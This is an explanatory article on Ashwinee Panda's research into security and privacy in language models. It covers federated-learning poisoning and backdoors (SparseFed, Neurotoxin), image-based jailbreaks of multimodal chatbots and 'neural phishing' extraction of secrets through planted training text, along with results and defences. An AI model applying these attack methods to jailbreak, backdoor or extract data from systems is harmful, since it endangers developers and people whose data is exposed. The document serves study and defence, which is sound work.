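# Ashwinee Panda's research on data poisoning, privacy and shallow safety alignment in language models

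## Career and background concepts, 2016–2026

Ashwinee Panda is a machine learning researcher who works on the security, privacy and training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With co-authors on nearly every paper, Panda has studied how attackers corrupt a model through its training data, what a trained model reveals about the people in that data, and why the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests is so easy to undo.

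Panda earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Berkeley (2016–20), working with Joseph Gonzalez. According to an older CV, Panda was also chief executive from 2018 to 2022 of DiscreetAI, a now-inactive start-up that offered privacy-preserving machine learning as a service. Panda then completed a PhD at Princeton under Prateek Mittal (2020–24) and took up a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Maryland with Tom Goldstein. According to Panda's May 2026 CV, the fellowship ran from 2024 to 2026, and Panda started at Together AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, in 2025. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) also lists Together AI as Panda's affiliation.

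In 2024 OpenAI gave Panda a $200,000 Superalignment Fast Grant for work on shallow safety alignment, and the resulting paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed with three grants that year. In *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs*, Good Ventures describes one of them, for $218,000, as support for research on models that hide steps of their reasoning from human readers, but Panda's CV lists that sum for "efficient reasoning". The other two, for $310,000 each, funded work on reasoning models and pretraining datasets, according to Panda's website. Panda also received $150,000 for dataset research, but the CV lists the funder as FAR AI and the website lists it as Longview.

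Panda's research topics have changed between jobs. TRAILS, a Maryland institute for trustworthy AI, lists Panda's field as pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. At Together AI, Panda has turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, and co-wrote the company's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a dataset of 258,000 recorded attempts by AI agents at programming tasks. Panda says the research aims for safety, meaning control over what a system does; privacy, which lets people personalise it; and efficiency, which lets them develop and deploy it quickly and cheaply.

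### How a language model writes and refuses

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

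The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Whoever controls the software can change how the token is chosen. Always taking the most likely token removes chance. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature sharpens the distribution if that number is below one and flattens it if it is above one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely of the three tokens rises from 0.67 to 0.87.

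A language model draws each token of a reply with a probability that depends on all the earlier tokens, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of these probabilities. This matters for safety because a model may almost never open a reply with a certain phrase but readily continue from it if someone else writes it in.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the scores. In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text a little more likely. To do this, it uses the gradient, a vector whose entries show how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error.

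Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining but has a narrower purpose. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own notes so that the model learns their format and vocabulary.

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Two common methods are fine-tuning on example conversations in which the assistant declines, and collecting judgements of which of two replies is better, then training the model towards the preferred kind. Both methods shift probability from compliant replies to refusals, but neither is designed to delete what the base model learned, so a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation.

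A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes an aligned model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks are text, such as a disguised request or a string of characters that an optimisation program found by trial and error. People who can do more than send a prompt may also write the opening of the model's reply, change the temperature, or fine-tune the model again.

Researchers score such attacks by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the output the attacker wants. If an attack draws harmful answers to 45 of 100 test requests, its rate is 45%. The rate depends on the test requests and on the person or program that judges whether an answer is harmful, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Researchers also need a baseline measured without the attack, because a model may comply with some of the requests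 anyway.

A low success rate can also be misleading. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

### KL divergence

Attack success rate measures what comes out of a model. To find out where in a reply alignment has changed the model, researchers need to compare probability distributions, and the usual tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

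KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take just two outcomes, refusing and complying. An aligned model refuses with probability 0.9 and its base model with probability 0.1. Then

KL(aligned ‖ base) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats.

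The number can be read as a measure of evidence. An observer is given the aligned model without being told whether it is the aligned or the base model. Nine times in ten the model refuses, which favours "aligned" over "base" by nine to one. The other time it complies, which favours "base" by the same ratio. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence for "aligned" averages 1.76 nats per observation.

The divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions. In this example the probabilities mirror each other, so swapping the models doesn't change it. If the base model refused half the time instead, the divergence would be about 0.37 nats from aligned to base and about 0.51 nats from base to aligned.

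To apply the measure to a whole reply, researchers give the aligned model and its base model the same request and partial reply, then compare their probability distributions over the entire vocabulary for the next token. They repeat this at each token position. The resulting curve is high where alignment changed the model's predictions a lot and close to zero where the two models' predictions are still similar. Xiangyu Qi, Panda and colleagues use a curve of this kind as part of their evidence that safety alignment is shallow.

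### Federated learning, poisoning and backdoors

Panda's earliest security papers concern federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates computed on many devices. The data stay on those devices, whereas everything described so far assumes that one developer holds all the training data. The standard example is a phone keyboard that learns to suggest the next word without anyone uploading their messages.

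A single round is easiest to follow with a toy model that has one parameter, currently 2.00, and three phones. The server sends the value 2.00 to each phone. Each phone trains the model for a few steps on its own messages, and the phones end up with 2.10, 2.20 and 2.00. They send back only the changes: +0.10, +0.20 and 0. The server averages the changes, gets +0.10, and sets the shared parameter to 2.10. The next round starts from there, usually with a fresh selection of phones. In symbols, with n devices and an update Δᵢ from device i,

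w_new = w_old + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n.

In a real system, w and each Δᵢ are vectors with millions of entries or more, and the server often gives more weight to devices with more data.

The formula has a weak point because the server adds in whatever updates it receives. If the third phone belongs to an attacker and sends −3.00 instead of 0, the average becomes −0.90 and the shared parameter drops to 1.10. The server can't check the update against the messages behind it, because the system is designed to keep those messages on the phone. An odd-looking update doesn't prove an attack either, since honest people write in different languages and about different things.

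A common precaution is to cap the size of every update. With a cap of 0.20, the attacker's −3.00 shrinks to −0.20, and the parameter moves to about 2.03. The damage is much smaller, but the attacker still pulls the parameter in the chosen direction and can do so again in every round the phone joins.

In model poisoning, an attacker corrupts a shared model by sending manipulated updates to the server that trains it. In data poisoning, the attacker instead inserts chosen examples into the training data, and normal training on those examples corrupts the model. For example, someone might plant misleading pages on the web, knowing that a developer will collect them. Model poisoning allows any update that passes the server's checks, whereas data poisoning can produce only the updates that normal training would compute from some set of examples. However, model poisoning requires control of a participating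 device.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a small mark in the corner of a picture. An attacker can plant one by either route. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't alert the developer. Researchers therefore report two numbers: accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker wants to preserve, and attack success rate on inputs with the trigger. Much poisoning has other goals. A saboteur may want the model to fail on every input, and an attacker seeking personal data may want it to memorise what it would otherwise forget.

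In federated learning, a backdoor must also survive after the attacker's devices drop out, when updates from honest users' phones can gradually overwrite it. Panda has worked on both SparseFed, a defence against model poisoning, and Neurotoxin, an attack that makes backdoors more durable.

### Differential privacy

Training data can leak even if they never leave a phone, because the model updates the phone sends are computed from the user's messages, and a finished model can sometimes repeat its training text word for word. Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the remaining details may identify a person. Differential privacy (DP) replaces these precautions with a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output of the training procedure.

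Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose ε = 1, and let S contain every trained model that would complete a certain sentence with a certain patient's diagnosis. If training without the patient's record has a 1% chance of producing a model in S, adding the record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ, because e is about 2.718. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so, ignoring δ, adding the record can't lower the chance below about 0.37%.

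The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the data. If a guesser wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of absent records, then at ε = 1 they can correctly answer "yes" for at most about 2.7% of present ones, plus δ. More computing power or background knowledge can't raise this limit, because the inequality covers every possible output, and so every possible test on it.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, the probability of an outcome that starts at 1% can rise to at most about 1.1%. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the bound allows the same outcome to become almost certain. Real attacks may fall far short of the bound, so when ε is large, only tests on the model can narrow the uncertainty about how much it leaks.

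The term δ allows for a small chance that the main bound fails. A procedure that published one complete record, chosen at random from n records, would satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/n, even though it would clearly not be private. Practitioners therefore choose a δ well below 1/n.

The usual way to train a model under this guarantee is to modify each gradient step. The software computes a separate gradient for every record, scales down any that exceeds a fixed length, adds them up, and adds random noise in proportion to that length. The cap limits how much any record can contribute, and the noise is large enough to obscure a contribution of that size. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share. Each step uses up some privacy, and the losses accumulate, so two procedures that each satisfy ε = 1 on the same data satisfy ε = 2 together.

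The noise reduces accuracy because it blurs useful patterns, especially rare ones, along with private details. In several papers, Panda and co-authors look for ways to reduce this loss.

The guarantee also covers only one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each message is a record and a person wrote ten, a guarantee of ε = 1 per message weakens to ε = 10 for that person, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. To protect the person at ε = 1, the developer must treat everything they wrote as a single record, which requires more noise.

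## Attacks through model updates and images, 2021–2023

Panda's first defence against model poisoning grew out of a method for saving bandwidth. In federated learning, phones often upload over slow connections, and a full update has one entry for every parameter in the model. In *FetchSGD* (Rothchild, Panda and colleagues, 2020), each phone sent a compressed summary of its update instead. The server added up the summaries, recovered a close approximation of the top-k coordinates (the k entries of the combined update with the largest magnitude) and changed only those parameters. Discarding the rest would bias training, so the server kept it and added it to the next round's update. Earlier methods stored this remainder on the phones, which doesn't work if a phone takes part only once.

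### SparseFed

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) uses top-k selection as a defence by combining it with clipping, which caps the length of each device's update. The server averages the clipped updates, adds the remainder from earlier rounds and applies only the top-k coordinates. It stores the rest for the next round, a technique called error feedback.

Suppose a model has four parameters, k is 1, and the averaged update is (0.30, −0.05, 0.20, 0.02). The server adds 0.30 to the first parameter and stores the other three entries. If the next average is (0.10, −0.05, 0.15, 0), adding the stored entries gives (0.10, −0.10, 0.35, 0.02). The third entry is now the largest, so the server adds 0.35 to the third parameter and still leaves the fourth unchanged.

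An attacker who wants to change that fourth parameter needs an entry large enough to reach the top k, but clipping limits how large an entry can be. Spreading the update over many coordinates shrinks each entry further. For example, an update of length L spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates has entries of only L/100. Concentrating the update on a few coordinates makes the entries larger but gives the attacker less control over what the model learns.

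Both parts of the defence are necessary. When Panda and colleagues removed clipping, attackers magnified their updates until those updates filled the top k, and the model learned every wrong label the attackers wanted. With clipping, even an attacker who knew which coordinates the server would change gained almost nothing.

### The certified radius

Clipping limits what an attacker can add in one round, but the damage can grow in later rounds because honest devices compute their updates from the altered model. Panda and colleagues therefore derived a certified radius, an upper limit on the distance between the final model under attack and the model that the same training would have produced without the attack. They measured this distance as the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' parameters.

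Let g_t be this distance after round t, and let λ_t be the learning rate, the factor by which the server scales the update. The attackers can add at most ρ to the averaged update in each round, and the model has d parameters. A constant c describes how sensitive training is: if the models are a distance g apart, each coordinate of the honest update differs by at most c·g. All d coordinates together can then differ by d·c·g, so

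g_t ≤ (1 + λ_t·d·c)·g_{t−1} + λ_t·ρ.

Over T rounds, with Λ(T) as the sum of the learning rates, the paper gives the radius as

R = Λ(T)·(1 + dc)^Λ(T)·ρ.

With top-k selection, the server changes k coordinates in the poisoned run and k in the clean run, so the two updates can differ in at most 2k places. Writing w for the smaller of d and 2k, the radius becomes

R = Λ(T)·(1 + wc)^Λ(T)·(ρ + 2γ).

For a model with 7 million parameters and k = 1,000, w is 2,000, which is 3,500 times smaller than d. The new term γ limits how far the sparse update can differ from the full one. γ grows as k shrinks, because the server leaves out more of each update. The limit is therefore worse in any single round than without sparsification, but it grows more slowly over many rounds.

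The formula gives a reason to expect sparsification to help, but not a usable guarantee. Panda and colleagues say the radius may not be tight, and a rough calculation shows how loose it can be. They derive c = 1/4 for a one-layer network. If that value held for their model on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, wc would be 500. The learning rates in those runs add up to about 240, so the growth factor would be 501²⁴⁰, a number with about 650 digits. The measured distance between the poisoned and clean models was about 31,000, compared with 73,000 with clipping alone.

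The proof also has a gap. It replaces 1 + λwc with (1 + wc)^λ, which is a valid upper bound only if the learning rate λ is at least 1, but the learning rate on CIFAR10 never exceeded 0.2. At λ = 0.1 and wc = 500, the first expression is 51 and the second is about 1.9. A separate procedure in the appendix calculates the radius round by round without this step.

### How well SparseFed worked

The experiments give stronger support than the theory. In the main tests, attackers chose 500 test images, gave each a wrong label and tried to make the finished model reproduce those labels. Attack accuracy is the share of these images to which the model assigned the attackers' label. On average, two of the 100 devices in each round belonged to the attackers, and these devices sent identical updates.

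| Defence | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% |

CIFAR100 has photographs in 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values at each coordinate before averaging, and Bulyan discards updates that lie far from the others. Attackers can defeat Bulyan by sending identical updates, which look like a consensus because the distance between them is zero. The honest updates were widely scattered because each honest device held images from only one class. SparseFed avoids this weakness because it doesn't compare devices with each other.

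The 4.6% figure varies with the set-up. In an appendix table for CIFAR10, with 200 of 10,000 devices compromised, 25.6% of the attackers' labels get through with SparseFed and 92.6% with Bulyan.

SparseFed also lowers test accuracy by more than the 1% maximum that Panda and colleagues state in the introduction. Without attackers, their CIFAR10 model reached 90.0% accuracy with no defence, 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000 and 79.8% at k = 1,000. The 1% figure matches only the comparison between SparseFed at k = 50,000 and clipping alone, which reached 88.0%.

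The CIFAR10 tests used k = 1,000 according to the main text, but the appendix gives k = 5,000 for most of them, at which accuracy was 83.2%. The low attack accuracy therefore probably came with a loss of 7 to 10 percentage points in model accuracy. A milder setting can still help, since in a separate test at k = 50,000, attackers changed about a tenth as many labels as they did against clipping alone.

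Researchers still treat sparsification as a defence. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) groups SparseFed with three later papers that sparsify updates to weaken malicious devices, and the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) lists it among defences against poisoning.

In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that sparsification can help attackers. In their experiments, each device chose its own top-k coordinates before uploading, which made malicious updates harder to detect. Established defences such as trimmed mean worked against some attacks but failed badly against others.

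This doesn't refute SparseFed, in which the server selects the coordinates after averaging. Jin and colleagues didn't test SparseFed. The attackers they studied wanted to ruin the whole model and, in most tests, controlled 40% of the devices. Their result does show that sparsification alone gives no protection. They propose that the server check whether a device's chosen coordinates overlap with those of other devices, and then look for groups of devices whose updates point in suspiciously similar directions.

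### Neurotoxin and the lifespan of backdoors

Honest training mostly changes a small share of coordinates and barely changes the rest. SparseFed relies on this pattern, but an attacker can use it too. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) showed how to place a backdoor in the coordinates that honest devices rarely change.

An ordinary backdoor fades when honest training alters the parameters the attacker changed. For example, if the attacker raised a parameter from 0.2 to 0.8 and honest devices use it for their predictions, their updates may pull it back towards 0.2.

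Neurotoxin uses the shared model's changes in the previous round to predict which coordinates honest devices will change most in the next one. It sets those coordinates to zero in the attacker's update at every training step, so the backdoor has to form in the others. This adds one line of code to an existing attack. Avoiding too many coordinates is counterproductive, because the backdoor is harder to train in those that remain.

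For example, an attacker could cause a film-review classifier to label as negative any review that contains a certain harmless sentence about when the writer saw the film.

To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from when the attacker leaves until accuracy on inputs with the trigger falls below a threshold, which they set at 50%. Their written definition uses the first round below the threshold, but their formula uses the last round above it, so the two can give different lifespans if accuracy fluctuates.

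On a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for the ordinary attack. The ordinary backdoor was gone after 24 rounds, while some of Neurotoxin's effect remained for more than 170. The tests also covered image classification, and on most tasks Neurotoxin lasted two to five times as long as the ordinary attack. The server clipped updates in all these tests.

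Neurotoxin's advantage over the ordinary attack was larger with shorter triggers. Honest users type common words all the time, so their updates tend to overwrite a backdoor that depends on just one. Shortening the trigger from three words to one cut the ordinary attack's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32, while Neurotoxin's barely changed, from 123 to 122.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the backdoor's error rises when the model's parameters change. On CIFAR10, it rose less sharply with Neurotoxin, which fits the explanation that later training disturbs these backdoors less.

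Adding random noise to the model's updates cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin was affected more because the noise changes coordinates that would otherwise barely move. The noise was far too small to provide differential privacy.

SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin's backdoor but didn't stop it, even though it should defend well against Neurotoxin because it applies only the largest coordinates, which Neurotoxin avoids. Error feedback may partly explain why the backdoor survived. The server stores small malicious entries, which can eventually grow large enough to enter the top k if the attacker keeps pushing in the same direction.

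Later studies show limits to Neurotoxin's advantage. *DOPA* (2025) reports a much lower success rate than the original paper when the server selected the attacker fewer than ten times, compared with 40 consecutive rounds in the original. A longer attack period restored much of the effect. Neurotoxin is therefore a greater threat from someone who can keep a device in training than from someone who is selected only a few times.

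Newer attacks also last longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR10 and then left. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually weakened, while the paper's own attack remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds.

Defenders still have to account for Neurotoxin. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes it as a harder case for defences that look for updates of unusual size or direction. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, finds that continued training by honest devices doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, whose accuracy may settle at a lower level without falling to zero.

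### Images that jailbreak language models

Poisoning requires access to training. An attacker who has only the finished model can still manipulate its input, and has more ways to do so if the model accepts images. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), joint first authors Xiangyu Qi and Kaixuan Huang, with Panda, Henderson and other colleagues, showed that one specially made image can jailbreak a model for many different requests.

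The models in the study have an encoder that converts a picture into the same kind of internal vectors that represent text tokens. Because pixel values can change in very small steps, an attacker can calculate a gradient that shows how each pixel affects the model's reply, adjust all the pixels slightly in the useful direction, and repeat. Text can't change in such small steps, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker has to search through whole-token substitutions, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which will help.

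Images also offer far more possible inputs than text. In one of the models, a picture takes up the space of 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues calculate that the picture can have about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different values, while 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations.

They optimised the image x to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, which targeted one gender, one race and humanity in general. If y₁ to y₆₆ are the sentences, the program minimised

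−Σ ln p(yᵢ | x),

where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes sentence yᵢ after receiving the image. The optimisation used no requests for help with crime or disinformation.

The authors then paired the finished image with 40 harmful requests, collected ten replies to each from the model MiniGPT-4, and judged the replies by hand. The table shows how often the model complied when the requests came with an ordinary image, an attack image whose pixels could take any value, or an attack text optimised for the same 66 sentences.

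| Type of request | Ordinary image | Attack image | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

Compliance also rose sharply for disinformation and for violence and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. A slightly altered photograph of a panda also raised compliance on violence and crime, to 80.0%. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half the requests in these two categories when it received an ordinary image.

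The attack text was weaker in every category, even though finding it took about 12 times as much computation. It lowered compliance on violence and crime. Qi and colleagues caution that better search methods could narrow this gap. They note that shortly after the first version of their paper, Zou and colleagues published text attacks that work across many requests.

Two other models gave similar results on a larger automated test of 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text. The attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8% to 67.2% for MiniGPT-4 and from 34.2% to 61.3% for InstructBLIP. Both build on Vicuna, a language model that learned to refuse from example conversations. LLaVA builds on LLaMA-2-Chat, which was more thoroughly aligned on text. This lowered LLaVA's baseline to 9.2%, but the attack still raised it to 52.3%.

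These attacks required full access to the model to compute gradients. Images also worked on models other than the one used to make them, though less well. The best image made on InstructBLIP raised LLaVA's share of toxic outputs to 20.6%, less than half the effect of an image made on LLaVA itself. That comparison uses the strongest of several images for each pair of models, so a typical image would probably transfer less well.

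Qi and colleagues tested one defence, DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to restore a clean version. This should destroy the attacker's chosen pixel values while preserving the visible content. For the image that had produced 67.2% toxic outputs, DiffPure reduced the share to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise. An ordinary image produced 34.8%.

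DiffPure worked less reliably on the subtlest attack image. With that image, 53.6% of outputs had been toxic, and between 37.5% and 49.8% still were after DiffPure. An attacker who knows about the defence might also design an image to survive it. A company can run DiffPure on images sent to its own service, but someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

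## Private data in language models, 2022–2025

SparseFed and Neurotoxin concern poisoning attacks. From 2022, Panda also studied what outsiders can extract from a model, especially personal records in its training data or prompt. Most of this work relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Before the final training run, developers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates and numbers of steps, and keep the ones that work best. Each trial uses the private data, so the choice of settings can itself leak information. For example, a high learning rate might work best only when one unusual patient's record is in the dataset. Anyone who learns that the developer chose the high rate would then learn something about that patient, however much noise the final run adds. The reported ε should therefore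 account for the trials, but many earlier papers left out hundreds of them.

In *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) reduced the privacy loss from hyperparameter search by running a few trials at very small ε and extrapolating to larger ε. They multiply the learning rate η by the number of steps T to get r = η × T, which roughly measures how far training can move the model. A larger ε allows less noise or more steps, so the model can move further before the noise outweighs what it learns. They assume that the best r is a linear function of ε, r = mε + b.

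The developer tries several random values of r at ε = 0.1 and keeps the best, then does the same at ε = 0.2. The line through these two points gives r for the final run, and the software picks a learning rate and a number of steps whose product is close to that r.

On QQP, a language task about pairs of questions, the best values of r were 11.7 at ε = 0.1 and 17.55 at ε = 0.2. The line through these points has a slope of 58.5 and an intercept of 5.85, so it reaches 64.35 at ε = 1.0. The final run used this value and reached 84.7% accuracy, up from 82.2% in the better trial. The paper lists that run at ε = 1.2, perhaps because this figure includes the search. The rule fits less well on QNLI, another language task, where extending the line from the trials to the listed ε of 1.3 gives an r of about 13.3, but the table lists 26.52, twice as much.

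The search uses little of the privacy budget. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Panda and colleagues ran three trials at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 0.2 and a final run at ε = 0.88, for a total of 1.0. Simply adding the seven values would give 1.78, which is a valid limit but a loose one. Because each run draws fresh noise, a tighter calculation adds squares:

μ_total = √(3μ₁² + 3μ₂² + μ_f²),

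where μ is another measure of privacy loss, which rises with ε, and μ₁, μ₂ and μ_f belong to the two sets of trials and the final run. A trial with a fifth of the final run's μ therefore adds only a twenty-fifth as much under the root.

The next table compares the rule with two alternatives. One uses the whole privacy budget on a single run with random settings. The other picks the best settings from a large grid without counting the privacy loss from the search. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the right answer.

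| Dataset | One random setting | Linear scaling | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, no public data | 44.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR100 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet | 81.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| SQuAD | 49.3 | 78.1 | 82.4 |

The theory behind the rule assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks don't have, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments. The rule also fails when the total budget is small and the task is hard, because the trials are too noisy to show which settings are better. It tunes only two settings. When Panda and colleagues added the batch size and the clipping length to the product, accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 89.1% to 87.9% ± 1.9 points.

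### Private examples in a prompt

Private data can reach a model through its prompt as well as through training. With in-context learning, a developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the user's question, and the model follows their pattern. If a hospital uses real patient records as examples, a user can write a question that makes the model repeat them. Subtler attacks can reveal whether a particular record was in the prompt.

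In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) divide the private examples into non-overlapping groups. They ask the model the user's question once with each group, then combine the answers, adding noise. Each private example can therefore affect only one of the answers being combined.

For classification, each group's answer counts as a vote. Suppose the model labels a film review positive for seven of ten groups and negative for the other three. The software adds random noise to both counts and releases only the label with the higher noisy count. Changing one record can shift the vote to 6–4 at most, and the noise makes the two cases hard to tell apart. When most groups agree, the noise rarely changes the winner.

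Wu and colleagues set the noise so that the stated ε would cover 10,000 questions. With GPT-3 Babbage, accuracy on film reviews was 86.6% without examples, 92.0% with private voting at ε = 1, and 91.9% with an ordinary four-example prompt and no privacy. Because voting itself improves accuracy, a vote without noise is a fairer comparison. On news topics, accuracy was 52.6% without examples, 75.5% with private voting, and 82.2% with voting without noise. When the task was to sort questions into six types, examples barely helped, even without privacy.

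Voting doesn't work for free text because two long answers almost never match word for word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The groups could vote on each token in turn, but every vote would use up some of the privacy budget.

Wu and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors and adds noise. The model then writes candidate answers without seeing any private examples, and the software returns the candidate whose vector is closest to the noisy average. The second method counts how many answers contain each word, privately selects the most common words and asks the model to write an answer with them.

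The keyword method worked better than the vector method for questions about scanned documents. At ε = 1, it scored 59.9 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 37.8 for the vector method and 19.1 without examples. It also beat an ordinary prompt with one private example, which scored 50.7, because words that many answers share are more likely to be right. The vector method can only choose among answers the model wrote without the private examples, and these may not include a good one. On summaries of chat conversations, the best private method scored 40.0, compared with 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with an ordinary prompt.

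These gains require more computation. The document test used 100 groups, so each question took 100 model calls. The privacy budget also covers a fixed number of questions, and a service that expects more must add more noise to every answer. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) aims for the same guarantee but requires the model's scores for each token, whereas Wu and colleagues' method needs only the finished answers.

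### Neural phishing

Language models mostly memorise text that they process many times, so a card number that appears only once or twice in the staff emails used to fine-tune a model has some protection. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Teach LLMs to Phish* that an attacker can remove this protection by planting text in the training data beforehand. They call the attack neural phishing.

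The attacker plants a few dozen short, harmless-looking texts that end in made-up personal numbers, for example on a web page that the developer will collect. Training on these texts makes the model more likely to memorise numbers in similar contexts. The company then fine-tunes the model on private data that includes a real person's number. The attacker does nothing at this stage. Once the model is available, the attacker prompts it with text similar to what preceded the real number, and the model may continue with the correct digits.

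The attacker needs a rough idea of the secret's context, such as that it follows a short biography, but doesn't need to know any part of the secret itself. The planted text must also enter training before the secret does. In many tests, the attacker prompted the model with the exact words that preceded the secret. Knowing those words turned out to be unnecessary, since prompts with the right structure but randomly changed personal details worked better.

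In the standard test, Panda and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, emails from the energy company Enron and a 12-digit secret that appeared twice. Planting fifty sentences unrelated to the secret's context let the attacker recover all 12 digits about 10% of the time. Without planted text, the attack never succeeded. Planted biographies of a historical figure raised the rate to about 40%, and text that matched the secret's context raised it to about two-thirds. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 50%, and its opening figure extends this to 80% for attackers with more knowledge and secrets that appear more often.

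The attacker recovered at most 1% of 21-digit secrets that appeared once, but nearly 20% of those that appeared twice. The attack also succeeded more often on models that were larger (the sizes tested were 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) or had been pretrained for longer. Panda and colleagues suggest that models learn the secret faster when they already predict ordinary text well.

Further training on clean data weakened the attack. When the planted text entered about a third of the way through pretraining, the attacker still succeeded about 30% of the time after 10,000 clean steps. When it entered at the end of pretraining, the rate was almost 10%. The secret itself faded faster, and success fell to zero when the attacker had to wait 1,000 steps after the model last trained on it. This matters for the headline rates because most tests let the attacker query the model at every training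 step, while a real attacker usually has to wait for the finished model.

The paper offers little evidence on defences. Companies often remove duplicate text from training data, which reduces memorisation, but the attack still worked when every planted text was different. Panda and colleagues also formatted the planted numbers so that a simple filter for long numbers would miss them. A stricter filter might catch these numbers, but the researchers argue that removing all numbers would make the model worse at mathematics.

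Panda and colleagues discuss two other defences without testing them. A developer could add dummy numbers for the model to repeat in place of real ones, or could fine-tune with differential privacy, which would limit how much the model memorises about any one record. That guarantee weakens if a secret appears in several records. They wrote that no method could efficiently fine-tune a billion-parameter model with differential privacy without badly damaging its quality. That claim was already doubtful when the paper appeared in March 2024, because Panda and other colleagues had released a promising method two months earlier.

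Later attacks expose private data in other ways. In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a model trained to reveal personal details on request, and the victim merges it with their own. One attacker in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) can interfere with training directly, and makes the model worse at predicting false alternatives to a secret number so that the true number becomes the most likely continuation.

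### Fine-tuning with one noisy number

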